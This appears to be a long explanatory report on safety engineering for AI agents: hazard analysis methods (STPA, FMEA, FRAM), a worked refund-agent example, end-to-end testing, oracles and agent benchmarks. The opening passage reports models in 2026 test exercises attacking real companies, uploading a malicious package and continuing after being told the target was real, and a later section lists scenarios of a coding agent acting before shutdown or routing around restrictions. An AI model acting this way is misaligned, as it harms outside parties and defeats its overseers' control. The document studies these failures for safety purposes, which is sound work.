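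The strongest evidence for biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, the copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. The model's reasoning during the run had classified about 1% that way. In other replays, researchers added evidence that the network was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the new evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

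The replays also weakened the reassuring interpretation of the research model's behavior. Starting from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. A single recorded stop is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, which also applies to Google's case. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google does not consider the incidents an example of misalignment, partly because of three stops.

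These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through runs in which the models had often already misbehaved, and because other language models graded most of the results. In a new simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is also newer. But an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, and the models were right when they said the environment was simulated.

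Anthropic has some evidence that training could have reduced the problem. For Mythos 5's final training, it had removed several exercises that teach a model to accept failure, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

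Some observers still see the test environment as the main cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that no model had decided to break out, and that the false information came from the test setup. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment. The models' behaviour also mattered, because a model that reliably stopped at the first sign of a real company would have prevented most of the harm, even with the open network.

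The difference matters most for what companies should fix. Sealing the network protects outsiders during a test, but many deployed agents need the internet to do their work, so the model's own judgement is one of the remaining protections. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and the safeguards are on. Later evidence makes the alignment failure look more serious, at least for Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately provided internet access, the model continued its attack even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

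Nearly all the evidence about the Irregular incidents comes from companies with a stake in how the incidents are judged. Anthropic has therefore engaged METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate all four of its incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. As of October 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

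## How hazards of the whole system are found before testing

A tester will add up the refund agent's payments for each return only if someone has already worked out that the total matters. The open network in the 2026 evaluations was also easy to find, but only by someone who thought to check. Safety engineers look for such conditions through hazard analysis, a structured study of how a system could cause harm. They can begin it before the system is built. The National Academies report puts hazard analysis first in assessing a safety-critical system, before risk estimates, safety requirements and tests.

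### Drawing the boundary

An analyst first has to decide what counts as the system. Rismani and colleagues draw the boundary around whatever designers, users or automated agents can control. In their example, a company repairing a roof can put a fence along the roof's edge but not on the neighbour's roof, so the neighbour's roof is outside the system.

If the analyst draws the refund agent's boundary around only the model, they can look for hazards in the model's output, such as invented refund policies. A request for a $175 refund is acceptable output, and so is a second one, because the $200 limit lies outside the boundary.

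A boundary around the six-part product includes the approval rule and the payment tool, so the analyst can find the split refund. But it excludes the supervisors, so the analyst would have to assume that they review every held payment properly, although a supervisor with 200 requests a day may approve most of them unread.

The widest of the three boundaries adds the supervisors, the finance department and the customers. The analyst can then ask whether supervisors have enough time and what customers do once they know the limit. But she has more people to interview and more connections to trace, so with the same effort she will examine each one in less detail.

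Defining the boundary also means stating the conditions in which the system will work. Khlaaf calls these the "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess them all, and recommends assessing each intended use separately. The retailer might specify that the system will issue refunds only to customers' cards.

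### STPA on the refund agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure based on Leveson's account of accidents, in which harm follows from missing or inadequate control. Its standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid. The retailer doesn't want to pay refunds it doesn't owe, and customers don't want to wait for money they should have. She then lists the states of the system that could lead to those losses, which are the hazards:

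- More than $200 leaves the retailer for one order without a supervisor's approval.
- The agent pays for goods that have not come back.
- A customer with a valid claim does not receive the refund on time.

To write the first hazard, she has to ask the finance department what its limit is for, because the approval rule mentions only single payments. If she copied the rule's wording and wrote "a single payment above $200 leaves without approval", the remaining steps would not lead her to the split refund.

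Next, she draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback. A controller can be a person, a department or a piece of software. Each one acts on a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls, and a wrong picture can cause an accident. The Mars Polar Lander shut down its engines too early, as Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction*, because a false signal gave its computer a process model in which the craft had already landed. The refund agent's control structure might look like this:

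| Controller | Control action | Information it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Finance department | Sets the $200 limit | Weekly totals for all refunds |
| Support supervisor | Approves or refuses a held payment | The amount, the customer's message and the model's summary |
| Approval rule | Holds a payment or lets it pass | The amount of that one payment |
| Model, run by the framework | Requests a payment | The conversation, the refund policy and earlier confirmations |
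| Payment tool | Credits the customer's card | The amount and the card number |

There is already a visible gap: the approval rule is supposed to enforce the limit, but confirmation of earlier payments for the same return goes to the model instead.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: a controller gives an unsafe command, fails to give a necessary one, gives a command too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a hold.

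| Control action | Unsafe when given | Unsafe when withheld | Unsafe when mistimed | Unsafe when stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests a payment | The customer has kept the goods | The customer has a valid claim | The warehouse has not yet checked the parcel | Does not apply |
| Approval rule holds a payment | The refund is small and valid | The payment brings the order's unapproved total above $200 | The tool has already credited the card | The hold expires before a supervisor answers |
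| Supervisor approves a held payment | An earlier payment has already settled the claim | The claim is valid | The warehouse report has not arrived | Does not apply |

The split refund appears in the second row, under "withheld". Rismani and colleagues require a full statement of an unsafe control action to name the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. Here, the approval rule does not hold a payment when earlier payments bring the order's total above $200, so more than $200 is refunded without approval.

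The last step is to find scenarios that would cause the unsafe action. The simplest is the one already described, in which the rule has no record of earlier payments. But there are others:

- The rule adds up payments, but the payment tool reports each one a few seconds late, and both requests for $175 arrive before the first report.
- The model supplies the order number with each request and gets one of them wrong, so the rule counts the payments towards two different orders.
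- A clerk in one of the retailer's shops has already refunded part of the price in cash, and the tills do not report to the rule.

The resulting constraint is that the retailer must not pay out more than $200 per order, instead of per payment, without a supervisor's approval. An engineer might have thought of adding up the payments without any formal method, but the scenarios show that the rule also has to count payments still in progress, take order numbers from the order database and include refunds made in shops. With those changes, the rule allows the first $175 payment and holds the second, because the total would reach $350. Each scenario can also become an end-to-end test.

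The example makes STPA look better than it should, because the split refund was known before the analysis began. The new constraint also doesn't cover a customer who buys her pans in four orders of $190 each. The analyst would have needed to state the hazard per customer to include that case.

### From constraints to enforcement

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents and extends it to produce rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with separate tools to list events, change them and send emails. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails her colleagues about the change, revealing the appointment. There is no attacker, and all the tools work properly.

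Doshi and colleagues start from what each person values. The user values privacy and her colleagues value prompt notice. These values lead to two precise rules. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user. It would also check that the agent made the calls the rules require. In the refund agent, similar software could allow every search of the order database and require a supervisor to review any payment that would bring an order's total refunds above $200.

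Doshi and colleagues checked the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model of a system for violations of a required property. Alloy quickly found sequences of tool calls that leaked private information when the model lacked the rules. After the rules were added, it found none among all the sequences up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The proof covers only a simplified model and depends on someone having correctly labelled which information is private. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce such rules on a running agent.

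### Failing parts and everyday variation

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, starts from the parts. An engineer lists each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. For the refund agent, she might write that the payment tool can go offline and leave customers unpaid, or that the search index can return an outdated policy. The list would help the retailer decide where it needs backups. It would omit the split refund unless she counted that as a failure of the model, even though the model's specification allows it.

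Leveson and Thomas write that it is safe to study a system's parts separately only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the system, and have no feedback loops between them, and if examining their interactions in pairs is enough. Their handbook describes a flight simulator in Graz where the rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. An engineer looking only at the pedals might have missed this and ordered stronger ones.

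Khlaaf adds that FMEA relies on measured rates of random failure, as when radiation damages a circuit. Software failures come from the design, so their rates can't be measured in the same way. The two methods overlap. A presentation published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) shows failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, unsafe scenarios without any failure, and a large area in between that several methods cover.

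Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that develops out of ordinary work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the analyst divides the work into functions, such as "approve a refund", and records up to six things about each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst then asks what happens when several functions vary at once, each within its normal range.

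Suppose supervisors receive 20 requests a day in January and 100 in June. They spend less time on each one and rely more on the model's summaries, which have usually been right. The warehouse is also busier and starts to open only some of the parcels. Each change is a reasonable response to a heavier workload, but together they let an empty box through. The control structure is the same as in January, so an STPA diagram would look the same, though a careful analyst might still have listed an overworked supervisor among her scenarios.

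### What the methods have found in AI

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues published an early adaptation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI, citing only a handful of earlier applications. They analysed a model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they drew three boundaries, around stages such as data collection, model development and use in the clinic. The lead author carried out the analyses using information from developers and published work. For the image generators, she also interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen.

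The four steps needed few changes. Rismani and colleagues had to widen the list of losses beyond injury and damage to include losses such as patients' privacy and artists' creativity. Many of the scenarios involved people rather than models. Developers often worked with data that another team had collected, and had no way to report problems to that team. In the sepsis project, the control structure depended on hospital policy. The software controlled the doctors if they had to act on every warning, but only gave them feedback if they could ignore warnings.

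None of the three systems was an agent that chooses its own tools. The study also did not check whether the hazards it listed occurred later, or compare its list with another method's results.

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a generic company that develops AI, which they reconstructed from laws, laboratories' safety frameworks and risk reports, and other public material. They asked how staff could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could run.

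Carlucci and colleagues began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for checking a description of how a system is supposed to operate for missing controllers, unclear responsibilities and poor coordination. Laboratories don't publish such a description, so the team wrote one from the public sources. The analysis found about 50 items that were incomplete or inconsistent. The sources mention pausing a model and reporting incidents but don't say who does either. They describe lists of permitted commands but not who keeps the lists up to date. They name someone who can extend a model's internal use before a full audit, but no one who can cut it back.

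The STPA covered three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven control actions, and found 22 ways those actions could be unsafe. In one, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen without any part breaking, because the decision has to pass through a slow procedure or the alert arrives late. OpenAI, for example, reports a 30-minute delay in reviewing its internal coding agents.

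FRAM led to four patterns:

- Permissions, monitoring and code review all become laxer together, because the same pressures act on all of them.
- The company installs a new model overnight, while its monitors are still adjusted to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until they become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

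Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was an ordinary software quality problem. They found more public information than they had expected, enough for a plausible control structure. But a responsibility that no document assigns may still belong to someone inside the company. FRAM is also meant for observing how people actually work, and the documents describe only how they are supposed to work. The study therefore lists possible hazards without ranking them or showing that any laboratory has them.

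### A safety case with no model of the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

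*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They found that the published paper setting out the case contained no model of the system or its surroundings. They couldn't tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome.

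The reviewers built their own model and worked out how harm could occur. They came to doubt that severe harm requires great stealth, because in some systems a single accepted change is enough. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Access to a powerful channel and the failure of ordinary checks mattered in both cases.

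The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion when nobody is hurt. Both events were accidents, so they show how much damage one change can do, but not how easily a scheming model could get such a change accepted. That would depend on what Gemini can access inside Google and who checks its work, which a model of the system would have shown.

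Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers this model from the start. They found that building one themselves deepened their understanding, but with closer contact with the developer, they could have returned the case early and asked for what was missing. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one.

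### How much the analysis adds

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's abilities or tendencies would not have revealed their findings. This is almost certainly true but a weak result, because a test of the model alone leaves out the safety team, the code reviewers and the delay before an alert. Mylius (2025) makes a more useful comparison in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He finds that STPA can identify causes that hazard analysis with no set method may miss, and recommends it as a complement to model evaluations. Only a test can show how often a model splits large refunds, whether one in ten or one in a million.

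Researchers could test whether STPA finds real hazards by giving analysts a system that has already had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas write that in some comparisons of this kind only STPA found the cause, and that STPA found everything the older methods did and more, at lower cost. The handbook's introduction gives no figures for these claims, refers readers to workshop presentations, and comes from the people who developed the method. Neither Rismani's team nor Carlucci's tried such a test on AI. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, two of whom, Sean Fillingham and James Walpole, worked on both the coding-agent study and the review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

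The claim about how much effort STPA takes is also disputed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive, and Rismani and colleagues say it takes adequate expertise and time.

Results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people with the same sources would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to open an analyst's judgements to criticism, not to remove them. Neither they nor Rismani and colleagues had a second team repeat the work, so the size of the difference is unknown. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find. This would not have helped the analyst who copied the finance department's rule, because she made her mistake in the first step.

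Language models can help find hazards, but they introduce their own biases. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to generate about 250 scenarios, which they then checked, and another to sort them into 35 general types. They warn that using language models may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards in them, including altered system descriptions that steer the analysis and reports that are issued with unresolved errors.

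STPA also requires the analyst to list what each controller does. She can do this for the refund agent, which affects the world only through a few tools. The coding agent has just two actions, writing code and executing shell commands, but a shell command can do almost anything on a computer. "Executes commands beyond the assigned task" is a correct entry, but an engineer can't tell from it which commands to block. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks because precise safety requirements are harder to write for agents with a wider scope.

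Analysts can partly avoid having to foresee every dangerous action by restricting states instead. An analyst preparing the 2026 evaluations would probably not have listed "uploads a malicious package to a public registry", but could have written that no traffic from the exercise may reach an outside machine. That constraint covers the upload and many other actions she would never have thought of. It works if ordinary software can enforce it. A constraint such as "the agent's code must contain no hidden weaknesses" is much harder to enforce.

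Hazards from an agent that deliberately works around its controls are even harder to find. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover such an agent. STPA can, and Carlucci and colleagues list scenarios in which the agent acts quickly before a shutdown takes effect or finds another route when a restriction blocks it. But analysts have to think of each route themselves, and the agent may find one they missed.

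Even a complete list can become incomplete when the system changes. If the retailer later gives its agent a tool for issuing gift cards, the model could refund $175 to the customer's card and another $175 as a gift card. A rule that adds up only refunds to the customer's card would let both through. The retailer therefore needs to repeat the analysis before connecting the new tool.

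## What end-to-end testing is and how it is done

The retailer knows from its hazard analysis that the refund agent could pay out more than $200 for one order without a supervisor's approval. Someone has to run the agent to find out whether it does this, and how often. An end-to-end test might start with a customer's message about a $350 coffee machine. The tester would then judge the final effect, which is the money refunded to her card and the records of the payments and approvals.

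A tester who runs all six parts but reads only the agent's reply has done a system test. To test end to end, she would have to check what happened to the money, because that is the finance department's concern.

Model evaluations, integration tests and red teaming all overlap with end-to-end testing. In a model evaluation, a tester might give the model the same message and grade the payment request it outputs, with no approval rule or card behind it. An integration test covers a connection, such as whether the framework waits when the rule holds a payment. Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise about how a system could fail or work against people's interests, and they would start it before anyone has built the system. Red teamers may use an end-to-end test to try out an attack, but the customer in an end-to-end test is often honest, as in the split refund.

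A field trial also uses the whole system, but with real customers and money, so its failures do real harm. Monitoring begins after launch, so it would reveal a split refund only after the retailer had paid it. Singapore AISI still considers monitoring essential because a system's behaviour may shift as its users and connections change.

"End-to-end" has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, where it refers to how a model is built rather than how it is tested. In end-to-end learning, engineers train one model to go straight from raw input to final output, such as from a car's camera images to its steering, instead of building separate parts to recognise the road and plan a path.

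### Why some checks belong at the ends

The best-known argument for checking at the ends comes from computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, software may garble the data while copying it, the network may lose or change part of it, or one of the computers may crash. The program can guard against all of these dangers by having the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. If the two differ, the program sends the file again. It would need this check even with a perfect network, which would remove only the network errors. The paper concludes that some functions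 can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at the ends.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example from MIT. A network there verified a checksum each time data travelled from one machine to the next, and programmers assumed that this protected their files. But one of the machines in between occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no checksum applied. The data passed every check, but some source files of an operating system arrived corrupted, and their owners had to correct them by hand against old printouts.

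The split refund has the same structure, since every payment passes its check and the problem appears only in the total.

Still, the argument only partly supports testing the whole system. Saltzer, Reed and Clark were discussing where to put a check in a working system, and their check runs on every file, whereas a test runs on a sample of cases before launch. If the retailer followed their argument literally, it would build a permanent check of order totals into its payment records, which would also cover refunds that no tester thought of. An end-to-end test can show that such a check is missing or broken, but can't replace it.

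File copying is also an unusually easy case because the original file is a perfect standard for checking the copy. There is no such standard for a fair explanation of the refund policy. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse, since a program can resend a damaged file but the retailer may never recover money from a fraudster. Somebody also has to decide where the process being tested starts and ends. A refund might end when the payment tool confirms it, when the money reaches the customer's card, or when it appears in the finance department's monthly accounts. A test that stops at the confirmation will miss later failures.

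The three engineers also saw value in checks along the way. Without them, a long file sent over a bad network might almost never arrive intact, and the program would keep resending it. Checks on each leg reduce this resending, so the engineers' argument is compatible with component tests.

### The case for running the whole system

Testers who run the whole system don't have to predict how its parts will interact. A tester who processes fifty large refunds may see the model split one, even if she hadn't thought of that possibility. But she will see only the interactions those refunds trigger, and she may see a failure without recognising it, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

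An end-to-end test also uses the real configuration, including the retailer's limit, policy documents and system prompt, so the result doesn't depend on a supplier's guess about them. This advantage shrinks with each part the testers replace with an imitation, and they have to replace some because they can't send real money to simulated customers.

Finally, testers in an end-to-end test can judge an effect that matters to somebody, such as an unapproved $350, whereas a component test can only compare a part with its specification. But they must be able to state that effect, which is easy to get wrong, as the retailer's own approval rule shows.

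A Boeing test flight provides evidence on all three points. On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew to the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to copy the time from its Atlas 5 rocket during the final countdown, but a coding error made it do so hours too early. After the capsule separated, its clock indicated that the time for an engine firing needed to reach a stable orbit had long passed, so the software skipped the firing. Controllers commanded it from the ground, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to dock with the station, and it landed after two days.

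Boeing had tested the software in segments. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, programme manager John Mulholland said that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours of computer time, and that his team thought it more logical to divide the mission. Boeing's joint simulations with United Launch Alliance, the rocket's maker, stopped when the capsule left the rocket, before the engine firing due about half an hour after lift-off.

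During the flight, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a worse error. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which carries thrusters and fuel. The thruster controller needed one map of the thrusters for the joined spacecraft and another for the module alone, but Boeing had loaded only the first. The discarded module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. The ground test had missed the error because the real controller was in New Mexico for another test, and the team had used an emulator in its place that also lacked the correct map. With the real controller back in the laboratory, engineers reran the separation sequence, found the error and sent up a correction in time.

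The clock error supports the point about prediction. Mulholland said that running the joint simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed it, so Boeing didn't need all 25 hours. But he said the team hadn't recognised that the clock mattered, so they wouldn't have known to add those minutes, whereas a full run would have included them anyway.

Running the whole mission in a test helps only if the parts tested match the parts that will fly. The thruster error supports this point, because a short test with the real controller would have caught it, while a full run with the same emulator would have missed it.

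Neither error was strictly an interaction failure, because correct code and a complete set of maps would have removed both hazards. End-to-end tests also catch faulty parts that earlier tests missed.

Starliner had a third problem that a ground simulation would probably have missed. The capsule had trouble connecting to NASA's communication satellites 37 times, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia. NASA traced this to radio interference, which a simulation would have included only if someone had expected it.

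In March 2020, NASA and Boeing's joint review listed 61 corrective actions, including better end-to-end tests with emulators similar enough to the real flight system to expose such errors. By July the list had grown to 80 recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that 21 of them concerned testing and simulation. One required an end-to-end test before every flight. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) adds that this test should use as much real flight hardware as possible. Before the second flight, controllers rehearsed the whole mission, from 26 hours before launch through docking to landing, according to SciTechDaily. The programme still had problems on the later crewed flight, when the spacecraft lost control for a time before docking, and NASA (2026)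 gave that flight its highest mishap classification.

### Testing the refund agent step by step

The test scenarios come from the hazard analysis. They include the coffee machine, the customer who has already received part of the price in cash at a shop, and the customer who returns four orders of pans at $190 each. They should also include ordinary requests, such as the $120 headphones, which the agent should refund without involving anyone, and the $480 television, which it should refer to a supervisor. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to map all the categories and variations before choosing cases from each, and to start with a small sample that exposes early problems. It also recommends comparing invented cases with real users' logs and asking experts to review the cases. Here, the support supervisors could judge whether the invented messages resemble what customers write.

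Engineers then assemble the versions of the model, system prompt, policy documents, filter settings and approval rule that customers will use. They should record each version so that they can tell later which combination passed. Singapore AISI adds that testers should reach the system in the same way as its users. The test should also reproduce any memory of earlier conversations, since a customer who complained yesterday may get a different answer today. The test environment has to be isolated from live accounts, and after the break-ins of 2026 the retailer has good reason to verify this itself.

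The next step is to simulate the customers, which recent benchmarks do with a second language model. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks built from the procedures of a large payments company. Each simulated customer has a goal, some private facts and a few preferences, and reveals the facts only when the agent's questions or proposals call for them. The customer can also approve a transaction, but only on the exact terms proposed, so the agent must ask again if the terms change.

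This back-and-forth with the customer makes the tasks much harder. An agent based on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 43.3% of runs under normal conditions. Its success rate rose to 50.0% when the researchers gave it the right policy documents, and to 70.0% when they put everything the customer knew into the opening message. A tester who writes complete, orderly requests will therefore probably overrate her agent, though the comparison comes from one model.

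Simulated customers also make mistakes. With the original instructions, they broke the rules of the exchange in 4 of the 50 tasks, for instance by giving several approvals at once. Clearer instructions stopped this. Another agent's success rate ranged from 30.7% to 36.0% depending on which model played the customer, so a difference of two or three points between agents may mean little.

The retailer needs a copy of the payment tool that credits imaginary cards, and each run has to start from the same records. Microsoft designed its test environment ThinkingBox on this principle. In one task about a quiet room, the records start with an empty list of special requests and an open support ticket, and the task defines how the records should look at the end. The retailer also needs to simulate the supervisors. A program that approves every held payment is convenient, but some runs should use real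 supervisors with a realistic queue, because an overworked person may approve a payment for an empty box.

Testers have to run each scenario several times, since the model may split one refund and not the next. In *BizAgentBench*, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of runs but completed only 40.0% of the tasks in all three attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have completed about 23% in all three (0.613³), so some tasks must be consistently easier for it than others. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports the same pattern on 555 tasks in sales, support and similar work. Its best system averaged 85.5% and completed 78.2% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with the roughly 63% expected if every task were equally hard. A tester therefore learns more from varied scenarios than from repeating a few. The number of runs she needs depends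 on how rare a failure she wants to detect.

The tester should also introduce faults on purpose. For example, she might add last year's refund policy to the search index alongside the current one and see which the agent follows. Zhao and colleagues mix outdated and current guidance throughout their 789 documents, and note that an expired document can still be the right one, as when an old insurance policy covers a past accident. Similarly, a coffee machine bought in December may still fall under December's refund terms. The tester therefore has to work out the correct answer before she can grade the agent's.

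Testers can also slow a tool down. Suppose the retailer has changed its approval rule to add up all payments for an order. If the payment tool reports each payment ten seconds late, both requests for $175 may reach the rule before the first payment appears in the total. The system would pass a test at normal speed, but a test with the delay would reveal that the rule ignores payments still in progress. Cutting the connection just after a payment would show whether the framework pays the customer twice.

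The retailer needs thresholds to decide whether the agent is good enough. Singapore AISI suggests identifying failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall. If one occurs, the developers must fix it and test again. Where no absolute standard exists, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version, human staff or similar systems. An unapproved $350 is an unacceptable failure, while the retailer could compare the agent's politeness with that of its employees.

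The team reruns the whole set of scenarios after every change, whether that is a new model or an edit to the refund policy. The set includes scenarios that the agent once failed and now passes.

### What the oracle has to check

An oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether a test run passed. Suppose a customer returns the $350 coffee machine, the model requests two payments of $175, and the agent replies, "Your refund of $350 is on its way." The choice of oracle determines whether the retailer learns that the refund was split.

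| Oracle | Condition for passing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | The reply correctly confirms a $350 refund | Pass |
| Amount received | The credits to the customer's card add up to $350 | Pass |
| Single payments | No payment above $200 went out without approval | Pass |
| Total per order | Payments without approval add up to no more than $200 for the order | **Fail** |

The final-message oracle passes the run because the message is true. Checking the customer's card also gives a pass, because she received the right amount. The single-payment oracle is the most tempting mistake. A tester who takes criteria from the approval rule's specification will write this oracle, and it has the same gap as the rule. Only the last oracle checks for what the finance department wanted.

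Even that oracle needs to be designed as carefully as a corrected approval rule. It should take order numbers from the retailer's database and count refunds in cash.

Banerjee and colleagues at the software company Salesforce recorded a similar case in their benchmark. An agent charged a customer's $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it had taken the required actions in the required order, so three kinds of check passed. The run failed only because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. For four systems, they calculated that grading only the replies overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

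An agent that never pays anyone will always pass the total-per-order oracle, so the oracle has to be combined with a check that customers with valid claims get their money. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 165 tasks included a prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not use or a record it must not change. The systems complied with the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs on these tasks but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In about a quarter of the runs, the agent did nothing forbidden but still failed to do the job properly.

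Programs can reliably check objective criteria, such as payment totals, but not subjective ones, such as whether a refusal was tactful. Singapore AISI considers human graders the most reliable for subjective criteria, but they are too slow for thousands of runs. Language models can grade more runs, though their verdicts may vary from run to run and they may share the biases of the system under test. Singapore AISI recommends fixed rules for objective criteria and a language model for subjective ones. Banerjee and colleagues follow this division strictly. Their grading model receives only the customer's instructions and the agent's replies, and it can't override the results of the programs that check the records.

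Oracles contain mistakes too, so it makes sense to test them before relying on them. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on runs they knew were valid, including unusual ones, and on runs in which they had deliberately broken a rule. The retailer can easily do this by giving its oracle a record of two $175 payments and checking that it reports a failure.

### Scoring the outcome or the trajectory

Some failures are not visible in the final state. Zhao and colleagues describe an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 bill from it, and refunds later bring the balance back above $20. A tester who checks only the closing balance will miss the violation. To catch it, she has to score the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, as well as the outcome.

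The split refund lies between these cases. The card balance doesn't reveal it, but the payment records do, because they list both payments and would show any approval. So whether a failure counts as part of the outcome can depend on how much the records preserve.

*BizAgentBench* scores both. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the customer's goal, follows the rules along the way and leaves protected records alone:

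success = goal ∧ process ∧ protection

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a good result on one condition can't make up for failing another. These are the results for five of the ten models, in per cent of runs:

| Model | Goal | Process | Protection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 43.3 |
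| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 18.7 | 89.3 | 0.0 |

The gap between the "goal" and "all three" columns is the share of runs whose failures a tester would miss by scoring only the outcome. It is more than nine percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B (14 of 150 runs), about three for GPT-6 Sol, and zero for Claude Opus 5, which attempted each task only once. On these tasks, the strongest models failed mostly by not finishing the job, which outcome scoring also detects. Trajectory scoring matters more for weaker models, and perhaps for harms that are serious even when rare.

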